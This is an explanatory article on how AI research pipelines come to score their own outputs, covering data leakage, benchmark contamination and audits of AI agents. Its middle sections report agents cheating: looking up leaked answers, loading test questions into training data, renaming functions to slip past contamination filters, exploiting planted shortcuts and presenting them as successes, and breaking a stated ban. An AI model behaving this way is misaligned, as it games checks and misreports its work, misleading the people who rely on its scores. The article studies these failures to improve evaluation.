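# How AI-assisted research pipelines come to score their own outputs

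## What it means for a pipeline to score its own outputs

In machine-learning research, a scorer compares a model's outputs with the right answers, and the paper reports the resulting score. Self-scoring occurs when the answers, the test questions or the grade itself depend on the system being measured, or on a closely related one, such as another model from the same family. This can happen because a script runs two steps in the wrong order or because an agent rewrites a test it cannot pass. In both cases, the score is no longer good evidence of what the system can do.

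The problem is older than AI agents, but with agents it can occur in many more places. An agent is a language model that runs commands, edits files and works through long tasks with little human help. Laboratories now use agents to write code, run experiments, label data, build tests and grade results, so one model, or several copies of it, can end up producing both the work and the labels, tests or grades used to judge it.

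### From question to write-up

A research pipeline is the whole chain from an idea to a reported result. For example, the question might be which of a telephone company's customers are about to cancel, and the data would be customer records. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (Roy, 2026) uses a public IBM dataset of 7,043 such records from a fictional provider. Each record has a label that shows whether the customer left, and 1,869 did. When a scorer checks a prediction against that label, the label is called the target.

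The researcher next divides the records into a training set for fitting models, a validation set for choosing between methods, and a test set held back to measure the chosen method once. The researcher then trains several candidate models, selects one based on its validation results, and scores it on the test set. The write-up includes the score and describes how the team got it.

A scorer is anything that turns outputs into a number. For the telephone company, a simple metric is enough, but the choice of metric matters because a program that predicts "stays" for every customer is right 73% of the time on this dataset. Researchers therefore often prefer F1, which combines the share of flagged customers who left with the share of departing customers whom the model flagged. For software, the scorer is usually a test program. Essays and research proposals have no single correct answer, so they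 need a human grader or an AI judge, which is a language model that grades outputs.

Agents can take on any of these stages. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents, without human intervention, completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed between those months. Better choices about what to delegate may therefore explain part of the rise.

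### The independence condition

A score is evidence about a system when the system influences the scoring only through the outputs it hands in. Nothing else may run from the scored system to the target, the test items or the verdict. This is the independence condition, and a small graph shows it:

```
people, measurements ---> test items and targets ---> scorer ---> verdict
                                    |                   ^
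                                    | questions only    |
                                    v                   |
training data --------------> scored system -------> outputs
```

In the graph, the scored system can affect the scorer only through its outputs. No arrow runs from the system to the test items, to the targets, or directly to the scorer, and adding any of these arrows breaks the condition.

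The system should receive only the questions from the test items. If it also receives the answers, it can copy them, and matching the target no longer takes any skill. If whoever chooses which system to report uses the test results to decide, the test set has become a second validation set. Scores can also be unreliable when the judge and the system are built from the same base model. The two may share errors, and the judge will then accept mistakes it would have made itself, even if no data passed between them.

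When a pipeline uses a model's own answers as the answer key, the score can rise even though the model has not improved. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. The correct answers to 30 questions, picked at random, are missing, and an agent fills the gaps with the model's answers. The model now matches all 30 of those targets and about 60% of the other 70, so its score rises from 60 to about 72. If the agent fills in all 100 targets this way, the model scores 100. A far worse model would also score 100 against its own answers, provided it gave the same answers both times.

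The condition can also fail in work done openly and deliberately. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes an index of how much of the company's AI research its own model, Claude, performs. Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from under 1% in February, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervise. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Claude studied how each was carried out, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level of automation. The score therefore depends on a model related to the one being scored. The 26% may well be accurate, but a high figure could also come from an evaluator that sets a low bar for leading, and distinguishing the two requires people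 to rate the same tasks.

### Leakage, the problem before agents

Researchers have long known one family of these failures as leakage. A model receives information it would not have in real use, so its score comes out too high. Kaufman and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, defined leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". They drew on industry projects and on public contests where leakage had caused controversy. Their remedy was a "learn-predict separation", which keeps the material a model learns from apart from the material it predicts. They also described leakage using causal graphs, a precedent for the drawing above.

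Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews from across the sciences and found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Their online list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The 2023 paper sorts the errors into eight types in three groups. In the first group, training and test data are not cleanly separated. In the second, the model uses a feature it could not legitimately have, as in a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. In the third, the test set comes from a different population than the one the claim is about, as when a study of new patients tests its model on patients already in the training data.

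Kapoor and Narayanan also explained, in the survey's preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), why the safeguards used in prediction contests had not carried over to science. In a contest, an impartial third party builds the dataset and withholds the test set until the end, whereas in most science the researcher has all the data from the start. Human researchers made the errors in this survey, but an agent that writes the data split, the training code and the evaluation script has the same access to the test set unless someone withholds it.

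Contamination is a kind of leakage in which test questions or answers reach a model through its training data, through search or through files in its environment. Usage varies, and *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) applies the word to any influence of test-set information on a model's development.

### Six ways the condition fails

- Test answers reach the model or the agent, through training data, a web search or a file that somebody left in its environment.
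- The code that divides or prepares the data lets information about the test items into training.
- The pipeline tries many variants against one test set and reports the winner, whose score is partly luck.
- A model writes the labels, and the same model or a relative then earns credit for agreeing with them.
- An AI judge grades its own outputs or those of a related model, whose habits and blind spots it shares.
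- The system under test, or a relative, produces the test items or the simulated world they come from, so the test may never touch what the system handles badly.

### Why nothing breaks

These failures need not produce an error message. A program that fills in missing values before it splits the data runs as smoothly as one that does so afterward. The score goes up, as everyone hoped, so nobody has much reason to look for a cause. The team then reports that it trained on one part of the data and tested on another, which is true but incomplete.

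Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil war far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan reanalyzed every paper their review found making that claim, and in each one the advantage came from leakage. One team had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Two others had wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and a fourth had included stand-ins for the outcome among the predictors. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that nobody could have caught any of these errors by reading the papers.

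A more recent case comes from the telephone data, in which customers who leave are the smaller group. Researchers often balance the data with SMOTE, which invents extra examples of the rarer class by interpolating between real ones that lie close together. Roy trained ten kinds of classifier with fifteen random seeds and found that running SMOTE before the split raised F1 for the leavers by 13.1 percentage points over a clean pipeline. The score rose because about 36% of the invented training points were interpolated from customers in the test set. When Roy kept the faulty order but gave the rare class more weight instead of inventing examples, the inflation disappeared. So a reader who knows that a team prepared its data too early still can't tell how wrong the score is, and Roy found that studies on this dataset rarely give enough detail to establish even the order. Automated write-ups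 can omit more than that. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) found that two AI scientist systems sometimes made up their own datasets without mentioning it in the paper.

### Mistakes, defaults and exploitation

The number is equally wrong whether or not anybody meant it to be, but the cause decides which check will find the fault.

An honest mistake is a departure from the plan, as when the plan calls for a clean data split and a line of code breaks it. Ordinary tests on code and data are good at catching such mistakes. For example, a program can search for the same customer on both sides of the split.

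Such tests miss an unexamined default because the code does what its author intended. For example, a team might choose a judge from the same family as the model being tested because it already has an account with that provider, without anyone asking whether the two models are related. The team can catch this by checking provenance, the record of what produced each label, test item and reported number, before it trusts any score.

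Knowing exploitation is one kind of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the task that the score is meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition, in which *r\** is the true objective, *r̃* is the measurable stand-in that training optimizes, and Δ = *r\** − *r̃* is the gap between them. Reward hacking occurs when optimization shifts a model toward outputs that maximize *r̃* while *r\** gets worse. A model can do this unknowingly, for example by drifting into long-winded answers because its judge rewards length. An agent that works out what the test program checks and then edits the program is exploiting the score knowingly. Checks in the code offer little protection against such an agent, since it may have changed them too. Better evidence comes from the trace, which is the full log of the agent's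 commands, outputs and, where available, reasoning, together with a second score from a scorer that the agent cannot edit.

It is often impossible to infer the cause from the result. Leech and colleagues marked which practices in their catalog could plausibly happen by accident. Eight of the ten kinds of contamination they list could. The exceptions are rewording test data to train on it and obtaining the labels of a private test. They also point to an incentive unrelated to AI agents. The publication process makes the designers of an algorithm evaluate its performance themselves and usually blocks negative results.

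### Self-training is not self-scoring

A model can learn from its own outputs without breaking the independence condition. Suppose it writes 10,000 solutions to mathematics problems and trains on those that a checking program accepts. If people wrote the test problems and worked out the answers, and none of that material was used in training, the test score still meets the condition, no matter how much of the training data the model wrote.

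The same applies to training on AI feedback, in which AI judges replace human annotators as the source of reward. Wang and colleagues warn that the reward then inherits the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases, which is a reason to expect flaws in the trained model. Revealing those flaws requires a test with independent answers, not a final grade from the judge that supplied the reward. The model was trained to produce outputs that judge scores highly, so a high grade may show only that the training succeeded at this.

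## Test answers that reach the model or agent

Test answers can reach a model through training data, web searches and stray files. They can also leak through the notes a research agent carries from one task to the next, and an agent that assembles training data for another model can end up including the test in it.

### Copies in the pretraining text

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Popular tests circulate on the web too, so copies end up in that text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how such copies affect test scores in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*. The group, from Stanford, the open research lab EleutherAI and elsewhere, trained dozens of small models from scratch on ordinary web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of a test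 called MATH. The test has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Each model then wrote out its own solutions, and a program checked the final answers.

Models with ten or fewer copies of the test problems in their training text scored about the same as clean models, which had none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. For the largest model, which had 344 million parameters, 100 copies make up about 2% of the training text. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to the clean models' level, which was close to zero. The gains therefore came from memorization. But models this small can hardly solve competition problems at all, so memorization was the only way they could improve. The researchers accept that in a much larger model, memorization and real ability would interact in ways their experiments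 can't show.

The loss is also a more sensitive measure than the score. It is high when a model gives the reference solutions a low probability, and the results suggest that a leak can lower it well before the score changes. The team fitted curves to their results to estimate the lowest loss that clean training could reach with unlimited computing power. With a single copy of the test in the training data, almost all the models had a loss below that estimate. The estimate assumes that the fitted curves hold far beyond the data.

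Later training changes the inflation again. When the team kept training on fresh text, the loss on the test fell for clean models and rose for contaminated ones, because the new text diluted the leaked copies. The team also tried fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples, using MATH's own training problems, which is legitimate. This lowered the test loss for models with fewer than ten leaked copies and raised it for models with more. So a result that gets worse after fine-tuning, which normally looks like damage, may mean that the effect of a leak is fading. Schaeffer and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Kocyigit, in which the leak came in a later, continued stage of pretraining and fine-tuning on the training set improved test results. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) warns that contamination can look dormant after pretraining and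 still be amplified by later training, so a clean result at that stage doesn't rule out inflated scores in the finished model.

A contaminated model's score also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token (a word or word fragment). At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token. Raising the temperature to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models and cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, to about the level of clean models.

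Long answers are harder to recite than short ones because the model has to stay on the memorized path at every token. If it does so with a probability of 99% each time, it completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution less than 2% of the time. In the experiments the loss at the *t*-th token roughly followed

*L*(*t*) ≈ *E* + *A* · *t*^(−*α*)

and the chance of reciting a whole solution is about e raised to minus the sum of these losses. If *E* is above zero, that chance shrinks exponentially with length. With enough copies, *E* is close to zero and *α* is above 1. The losses then fall so quickly that their sum stays finite, and the model can recite a solution of any length with a fixed probability. A higher temperature *τ* lowers the exponent to roughly *α*/*τ*, which can undo this. Multiple-choice answers are only a few tokens long, so length gives them no such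 protection.

For models of ordinary size, the evidence comes from re-created tests. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites GSM1k, a faithful re-creation of a well-known school arithmetic test. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on the original.

### Answers found by searching

Even if a model wasn't trained on a test's answers, an agent with search may be able to look them up. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI tested three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-written questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They logged every source the agents retrieved and looked for copies of the tests on Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets. For about 3% of questions, the agents had reached a dataset containing the answers. The rate was about 3.4% on Humanity's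 Last Exam, 1% on SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA. In one log, an agent compared its own wrong answer with the one in the dataset and submitted the dataset's answer instead.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents did better on the affected questions than on the rest, by more than 10 points for one agent and 20 for another. Those questions might have been easier, so the team ran them again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. On GPQA, the agents did no better on the affected questions, yet blocking the site lowered one agent's score, an effect the simpler comparison had not shown.

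The leak has little effect on an agent's score for the whole test. If the 15% means percentage points, one agent's 84 affected questions on Humanity's Last Exam gave it about 13 extra correct answers out of 2,500, or half a point. But the leading systems can be very close. Han and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 beat its o4-mini by only 2.2 points on this test, and that a single point can change the ranking. They also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, so only the Perplexity agents would have gained in a joint ranking.

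The 3% is a rough count and probably low. The detector searched only web addresses for "huggingface" together with the test's short name, so it missed copies on every other site. It could also produce false matches. The short name for Humanity's Last Exam was "hle", which would also match a dataset about athletes because the word contains those letters.

Han and colleagues recommended testing search agents on tasks made for searching, such as BrowseComp, but answers to those tasks leak too. In March 2026 Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp results of its model Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved detector flagged answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. For the multi-agent version, Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 flagged problems. The model still got 8 of them right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the best single-agent version, Anthropic marked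 three newly flagged answers wrong without rerunning the problems. It did the same with nine answers from the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose score fell from 74.72% to 74.01% (*System Card*, 2026). Marking all 11 multi-agent answers wrong would have lowered Opus's score by almost 0.9 points instead of 0.24, although the model could solve most of those problems without the leaks.

### Files and version history

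The answer may also be on the computer where the agent works. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, calls it solution contamination when an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the situation the test imitates. In late 2025, CAISI published examples that an AI tool had found in its old logs, after people confirmed each successful case.

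Several cases came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent must find a secret string. Somebody had left one of the strings in a configuration file, and agents found it. Other agents looked up walkthroughs posted online after the original contests. CAISI counted three solutions of this kind by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by o3.

In SWE-bench Verified, agents must repair real, past bugs in open-source software, and newer versions of that software contain the repair. CAISI had left internet access on so that agents could install packages, and in two of 498 tasks o3 used it to read the newer code. A program's version history can also reveal the repair if it includes changes made after the bug. Claude Opus 4 looked at such changes, though never at the official fix for the bug it was working on. Looking at a repair doesn't prove that the agent copied it, so *Maintaining Benchmarks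 Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) compares what a command printed from the history with what the agent then submitted.

CAISI found few successful cases and warned that its tool could have missed some. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, found a far higher rate after running 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and auditing every trace. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of all passes involved cheating, such as searching for published solutions or reading the secret string from the test's own infrastructure. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Kouremetis puts the NIST figure for Cybench at 0.3%, but that is a share of all logs, including failures, and comes from older models, so the gap between the two percentages overstates the difference in behavior.

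Removing the version history doesn't remove any answers a model remembers. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) describes work by Liang and colleagues in which models identified the file that needed changing more accurately on SWE-bench Verified than on tasks from other repositories. This gap suggests that the models were familiar with the test, but it doesn't show how they became familiar with it.

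### Memories and knowledge bases

Many agents for machine-learning engineering now begin a task with advice drawn from earlier tasks. A common test for these agents, MLE-bench, consists of 75 past Kaggle contests. The best system won medals in 17% of the contests in late 2024 and in over 60% by early 2026. Contest winners often publish their methods, and developers build their agents' knowledge bases from this sort of material.

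*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked at how such systems keep the contests they are tested on out of the information their agents use. Some agents search the web while they work and could retrieve the winning write-up of the contest they are solving. Others use a knowledge base prepared in advance, and their developers typically don't report whether it leaves out the tested contests.

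A few developers do exclude those contests by name, but this misses sequels. The AI Mathematical Olympiad has awarded two "progress prizes" on Kaggle. The second contest builds on the first, and one of its gold-medal entries reuses code from the first contest's winner. A knowledge base that excludes only the first contest by name can still contain part of its winning solution. An agent's own memory can have the same problem. Learning from experience is legitimate, but an agent that attempts the second contest before the first may start the first with notes shaped partly by the first contest's winning solution. The MLE-bench leaderboard has paused new submissions, partly because of concerns like these.

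Jin and colleagues propose splitting contests by influence. They set 12 aside as test tasks and let the agent learn only from 148 others that could not have been influenced by a test task, either as later editions or by reusing its solutions. The advice drawn from those 148 contests still improved the agent's normalized score by 123.9% over the same agent without it, and it helped on all 12 tasks, so a large gain from a knowledge base does not prove a leak. The split controls only the advice, but the winning solutions may still have been in the underlying model's pretraining data.

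### Training data built around the test

When an agent's task is to train another model, it can put test items in the training data. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a small base model on a named test, using four base models and seven tests across the study. The agents could use the internet and choose any method, but they were not allowed to train on test items. An AI judge audited the code and data from each run, and any run it flagged received the original base model's score.

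As the team added more agents, the audit flagged contamination 23 times across five of them. The most common and crudest method was to load the test questions directly. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit to the test. Some agents pasted test questions into their scripts and labeled them synthetic, and Claude Opus 4.6 once left the problems unchanged except for a suffix on the function names. Kimi K2.5 read the grading files of a health test and wrote training examples to match the criteria, so its data could be tailored to the test without copying any questions. Opus 4.6 also used a public dataset that contains problems derived from HumanEval, a coding test.

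At least one pattern looks like an honest mistake. The function-calling test BFCL is on Hugging Face with its evaluation data in a split labeled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to detect this. The renamed functions are much harder to explain as a mistake.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 23.2%, and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding exploits. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags, so capability alone can't explain them.

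A later re-audit largely agreed with the verdicts on PostTrainBench runs. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), which scores the research process from agents' records, ran its own cheating detector on 90 runs with published verdicts from the PostTrainBench auditors. The detector had no access to those verdicts. It flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which the auditors had found cheating. The record of the run it missed did not include the script that prepared the training data.

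Replacing a flagged score also affects the leaderboard. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026), a related test for multimodal models, resets any run that fails the audit to the base model's score, then averages three runs. If the base model scores 10 and all three runs score 40, one failed audit lowers the average from 40 to 30. The reset penalizes the agent but doesn't estimate what it would have scored honestly, unlike Anthropic's second run on BrowseComp, which did so for Claude.

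### What the remedies miss

The oldest defense is string matching, which searches the training data for text from the test. A public *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* does this for open training corpora. *BAITBENCH* (2026), citing earlier work, notes that such searches miss paraphrased items and datasets derived from a test. Two runs in PostTrainBench show that even a small change can evade string matching. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a careful filter that rejected any training example defining a function with one of more than 70 names from HumanEval. In the other, Opus 4.6 added a suffix to the function names, which would have let its examples pass that filter.

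Auditors who can't see the training data can question the model instead. They might reword the test and check whether the score drops, which worked for Schaeffer and colleagues. This method failed in *CleanScore* (2026), which created a leak by fine-tuning a model on some items from a multiple-choice science test. The model answered all 100 leaked items correctly and 98 of 100 reworded ones, so the audit did not detect the leak. The rewording had left the answer options unchanged, and the model could still recognize them. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tried statistical tests for memorized text and found that none could reliably identify which part of a benchmark a model had trained on.

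Canary strings are unusual pieces of text that test makers put in their files so that developers can find those files and leave them out of training. They work only if everyone who copies the test also copies the string, and Han and colleagues found third parties who had removed it. Copying can also get around access controls. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA both require permission to download, but users with permission had uploaded copies that anyone could download.

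Blocking websites only keeps agents from finding test answers on those sites. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, overall scores fell only modestly, and much of what the agents found useful came from papers, blogs and possibly other copies of the tests. The team also limited searches to pages from before each test's release. This lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, which suggests that agents had been finding answers on later pages, although the filter would have removed legitimate sources too. The filter also relied on the dates given on pages, so undated pages could get through.

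*Autonomous Research Agents* argues that the only lasting fix is to keep writing new test items that postdate the model's training. This prevents the model from learning the answers in pretraining, but CAISI points out that an agent can still find them during the test. Keeping the test private stops the agent from finding the answers on the web, but it can still find them in a forgotten configuration file. An agent that gets a score after each attempt may also be able to infer the answers from the scores.

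In Kouremetis's study, the strictest instructions against cheating cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Agents can also stop following instructions during a long task. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged a ban on generating training data through OpenAI's paid service, then broke it about four and a half hours later, probably because the rule was no longer in the text it could see.

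Only an agent's trace shows what it looked up while working. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) compared audits of the test files alone with audits that also included traces, and only those with traces revealed contamination at run time. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) checks more directly by giving an agent the correct answer in one condition and a matched wrong answer in another. If the score rises only with the correct answer, the agent is using what it was given. The comparison cannot detect answers memorized in pretraining, since those would raise the score even when the agent received neither answer.

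## Leakage in the data splits and features that agents write

An agent can leak test answers into training without finding a copy of the test, even if it uses only files it has permission to use. It writes the code that splits the data, prepares the columns and chooses the features, and a bad choice at any of these steps can give the model information about the test set.

### People, devices and copies on both sides

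A random split assigns each row to training or test separately. If the rows come in groups, such as several recordings of one person, most groups end up in both sets. With five recordings per person and a fifth of all rows held out, the chance that a test recording's other four are all in the test set too is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, a 2026 paper on gesture recognition, calls this subject leakage. The model can score well by recognizing the person, which doesn't help with people who aren't in the training data.

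*BAITBENCH*, a test of whether agents exploit flawed data, has a task with this fault planted in it. Each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and has the target

*y* = *β* · *x* + *b*ₑ + noise

Here *x* is a list of 50 features, *β* · *x* is the signal a model can learn from them, and *b*ₑ is an offset shared by all rows of entity *e* and unrelated to the features. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for the offsets and 0.1 for the noise. Without leakage, the best possible model predicts *β* · *x* exactly but misses the offset, so its root mean squared error (RMSE) is √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.0. An agent can instead find the entity's rows in the training set and average their targets. Rows from one entity have nearly the same features, so the average captures both the signal and the offset. With four training rows per entity, the RMSE falls to √(0.1² + 0.1²/4), or about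 0.11. The gain disappears for a new entity, which has no rows in the training set.

The real task is less extreme. The signal and the offset each account for 40% of the variance in the target, and noise accounts for the rest. If the total variance is 1, the best model that doesn't use the lookup has an error of about 0.77, compared with about 0.5 for the lookup. On new entities, an agent that relies on the lookup alone can only guess the overall average, and its error rises to 1.

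Whether the lookup is a fault depends on what the score is meant to measure. A telephone company forecasting for its existing customers can fairly use each customer's history, but the same score would be a badly wrong estimate of accuracy for new customers.

Near-duplicate rows can also leak the target, even without an identifier. In another BAITBENCH task, each public test row has four training rows with almost the same features and exactly the same target, so copying the nearest neighbor's target gives the correct answer every time. Roy notes that running SMOTE before the split can also create such pairs, citing work by Vandewiele and colleagues on birth data and a replication by Kabane on credit card fraud.

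### How often agents take the shortcut

Each BAITBENCH agent got a training set, a public test set and a program that scored its predictions on the public set. It could edit its solution and rescore it until time ran out. The team also kept a hidden test set with the shortcut removed. In a third task, the labels were coin flips. No honest method can beat 50% for long on that task, and a higher public score comes from fitting those particular labels, for example by trying many variants against them.

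The team ran seven agents on all three tasks at three dataset sizes, with and without a warning, ten times each. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, examined the code, logs and scores of 1,258 runs. On average, they judged that 57.1% of runs had exploited the shortcut. The rate was 82.5% for shared entities, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% for coin flips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of any agent, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%. But more than half of Kimi's runs recorded no experiments, and the rate among the rest was 46.8%.

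The gap between public and hidden scores was large in the runs that the judges flagged:

| Metric | Median gap, flagged runs | Median gap, other runs |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE (two regression tasks) | 1.005 | 0.012 |
| Accuracy (coin-flip task) | 25 points | 0.5 points |

The judges saw the hidden scores before they decided, so the gap isn't independent proof that they were right. It does show that the flagged solutions failed on fresh data.

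It is too strong to call all of this cheating. The plain instructions were to get the lowest error without using the test labels in any way. They did not mention shared entities, so an agent that averaged the training targets by entity broke no stated rule. The sample log in the instructions even included an attempt to use the target mean by group, although that attempt failed.

In the warned runs, agents were told about leakage, duplication and entity overlap, and instructed to report any they suspected and not to keep a result that depended on them. The judges still flagged 54.0% of these runs, compared with 60.2% of runs without the warning. Most of that 6.2-point drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell by 8.9 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro exploited the shortcut 8.3 points more often, though that rise could be due to chance.

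The warning did change what agents wrote. In matched pairs where an agent took the shortcut under both prompts, the share of write-ups in which the agent recognized the shortcut but presented it as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%, and the share in which it openly questioned the shortcut's validity rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. So a warning may help a careful reader of the write-up even when the score is still wrong.

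Asking four agents to reflect on each experiment, by marking it valid, invalid or unsure and giving a reason, had no visible benefit. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, the judge flagged 56.3% with this request and 55.6% without it. The comparison used only two repeats per setting, so it could have missed a modest effect. An earlier trial on a different task looked more promising, with agents cheating in none of three runs when given a single instruction to log experiments and in two of three without it.

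Both judges came from model families that also had agents in the test, so the team checked for favoritism. It measured how much the two judges differed on agents from other companies, then whether that difference changed when one of them judged its own family. The difference shifted by 0.8 points for the Claude judge and 2.5 for the GPT judge, and neither shift was statistically significant. A third judge, GLM-5.2, had no agents from its family in the test. It flagged 59.5% of the runs and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of them and with Claude on 93.5%. The original two judges agreed less often with people, each matching the human label on 19 of 25 usable cases, most of which were chosen because they were difficult. The judges' prompt also named the planted fault, and their evidence included the hidden score, so the result tells us little about how they would grade more open-ended work, such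 as an essay, from their own family.

In 404 of the 681 runs that both judges flagged, the agent had named the shortcut or questioned its method in writing. It questioned the validity outright in only 113. These counts are approximate because Gemini 3 Flash, one of the seven agents, classified the runs.

### Time windows that overlap

Daily data can contain near-duplicates even if no two rows look like copies. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) gave agents 178 features of futures contracts for each trading day, with the names and dates hidden. The main target was based on each contract's return over a 20-day window. Windows that start one day apart share 19 of their 20 daily returns. If daily returns are independent, the returns over windows that start *k* days apart have a correlation of about 1 − *k*/20, which is 0.95 for neighboring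 days and reaches zero only when *k* is 20.

Suppose an agent holds out a random fifth of the days for validation. About 96% of those days have at least one immediate neighbor in the training data, with almost the same features and target. A flexible model can reuse that neighbor's target as its prediction. The usual remedy is to leave a gap between the training and validation periods at least as long as the target window.

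The researchers ran four Claude models five times on each of ten prompts, which ranged from a fully specified recipe to a bare request for a high score. They compared the score each agent reported from its own validation with its score on four later years of data that the agent never saw. The score was a rank correlation between predictions and outcomes, and good models reached only about 0.12. Of the 162 valid runs that reported a validation score, 39 reported one at least 0.2 higher than they achieved, often three times the true figure. The main cause was validating on randomly chosen days, and 26 of the 28 runs that did so overstated their score by more than 0.2. Among the 115 runs that validated on days in time order, the median reported score was 0.009 below the real one.

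One prompt required validation with a gap, and no run with that prompt overclaimed by more than 0.049. The prompt also required ridge regression, a linear method much worse than decision trees at memorizing individual days, so the gap may not be the only reason. But many of the time-ordered runs used trees and were also accurate, which suggests that the split mattered most.

These agents had no reason to exaggerate, because their score depended on the later years. Random validation is a common default, and it's sound when rows are independent. On the seven prompts with intermediate freedom, Claude Sonnet 5.5 held out random days in 18 of 35 runs, Opus 5.5 in 5 and Fable 5.1 in none. Several Opus and Fable agents noticed the overlap and chose a split that avoided it.

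Even a leak-free score can predict later results poorly if it comes from an unusual year. The platform's practice year, separated from the training data by a gap, was unusual. On that year, 96% of valid runs scored below zero, while 98% scored above zero in all four later years.

An agent can also reach the correct final answer while using information from after the permitted date, and a check of the answer alone would miss this. *BuySideFlow* (2026), a test of investment research tasks, requires agents to use only information available at a stated time. Its audit found violations in 193 of 380 runs with the right result (50.8%) and in 66.3% of 520 audited runs with the wrong one.

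### Features recorded after the outcome

A careful split doesn't prevent leakage if a column contains information that won't be available when the model makes its predictions. In Bencsik and colleagues' study, a Claude Haiku 4.5 run used the other prediction targets as features and reported a validation score of 0.87. Those columns were blank in the later data, and the model's real score was 0.017.

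Hospital records contain quieter examples. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, asked agents to build models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital. In the main task, the model has to make its prediction at admission. The finished record, however, also contains the length of the stay, the procedures the patient had and complications that arose later. Bao and colleagues label every feature *j* by the time it becomes available:

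*A*ⱼ = 1 if *t*ⱼ ≤ *t*_pred, and 0 otherwise

where *t*ⱼ is the time when the feature is recorded and *t*_pred is the time of the prediction. A feature built from several columns takes the lowest label among them. A "risk score" that combines age with length of stay therefore gets 0, however harmless its name sounds.

The researchers first tried a simple procedure called forward selection, which repeatedly adds whichever feature raises the validation score most. It uses no language model or knowledge of hospitals. In all ten runs on synthetic records, it selected every leaking variable, adding the first at about the third step.

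That procedure maximized AUROC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Switching to AUPRC did not change the selection. AUPRC averages precision, the share of flagged patients who die, as the model flags more of the deaths. In MIMIC-IV, a real dataset of 430,731 admissions, with predictions made 24 hours after admission, the leaking features inflated AUPRC by 0.38 but AUROC by only 0.07.

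A leak can raise precision much more than AUROC because deaths are rare, at 2% of these admissions. Among 100,000 patients, 2,000 would die. A model that flags 1,600 of those deaths and 5% of the survivors raises 4,900 false alarms, so its precision is 25%. If a leak cuts the false alarms to 1% of survivors, or 980, precision rises to 62%. AUROC changes less because it depends on the false alarm rate, which falls by only four percentage points. A team that tracks AUROC could mistake the small rise for the result of good feature engineering.

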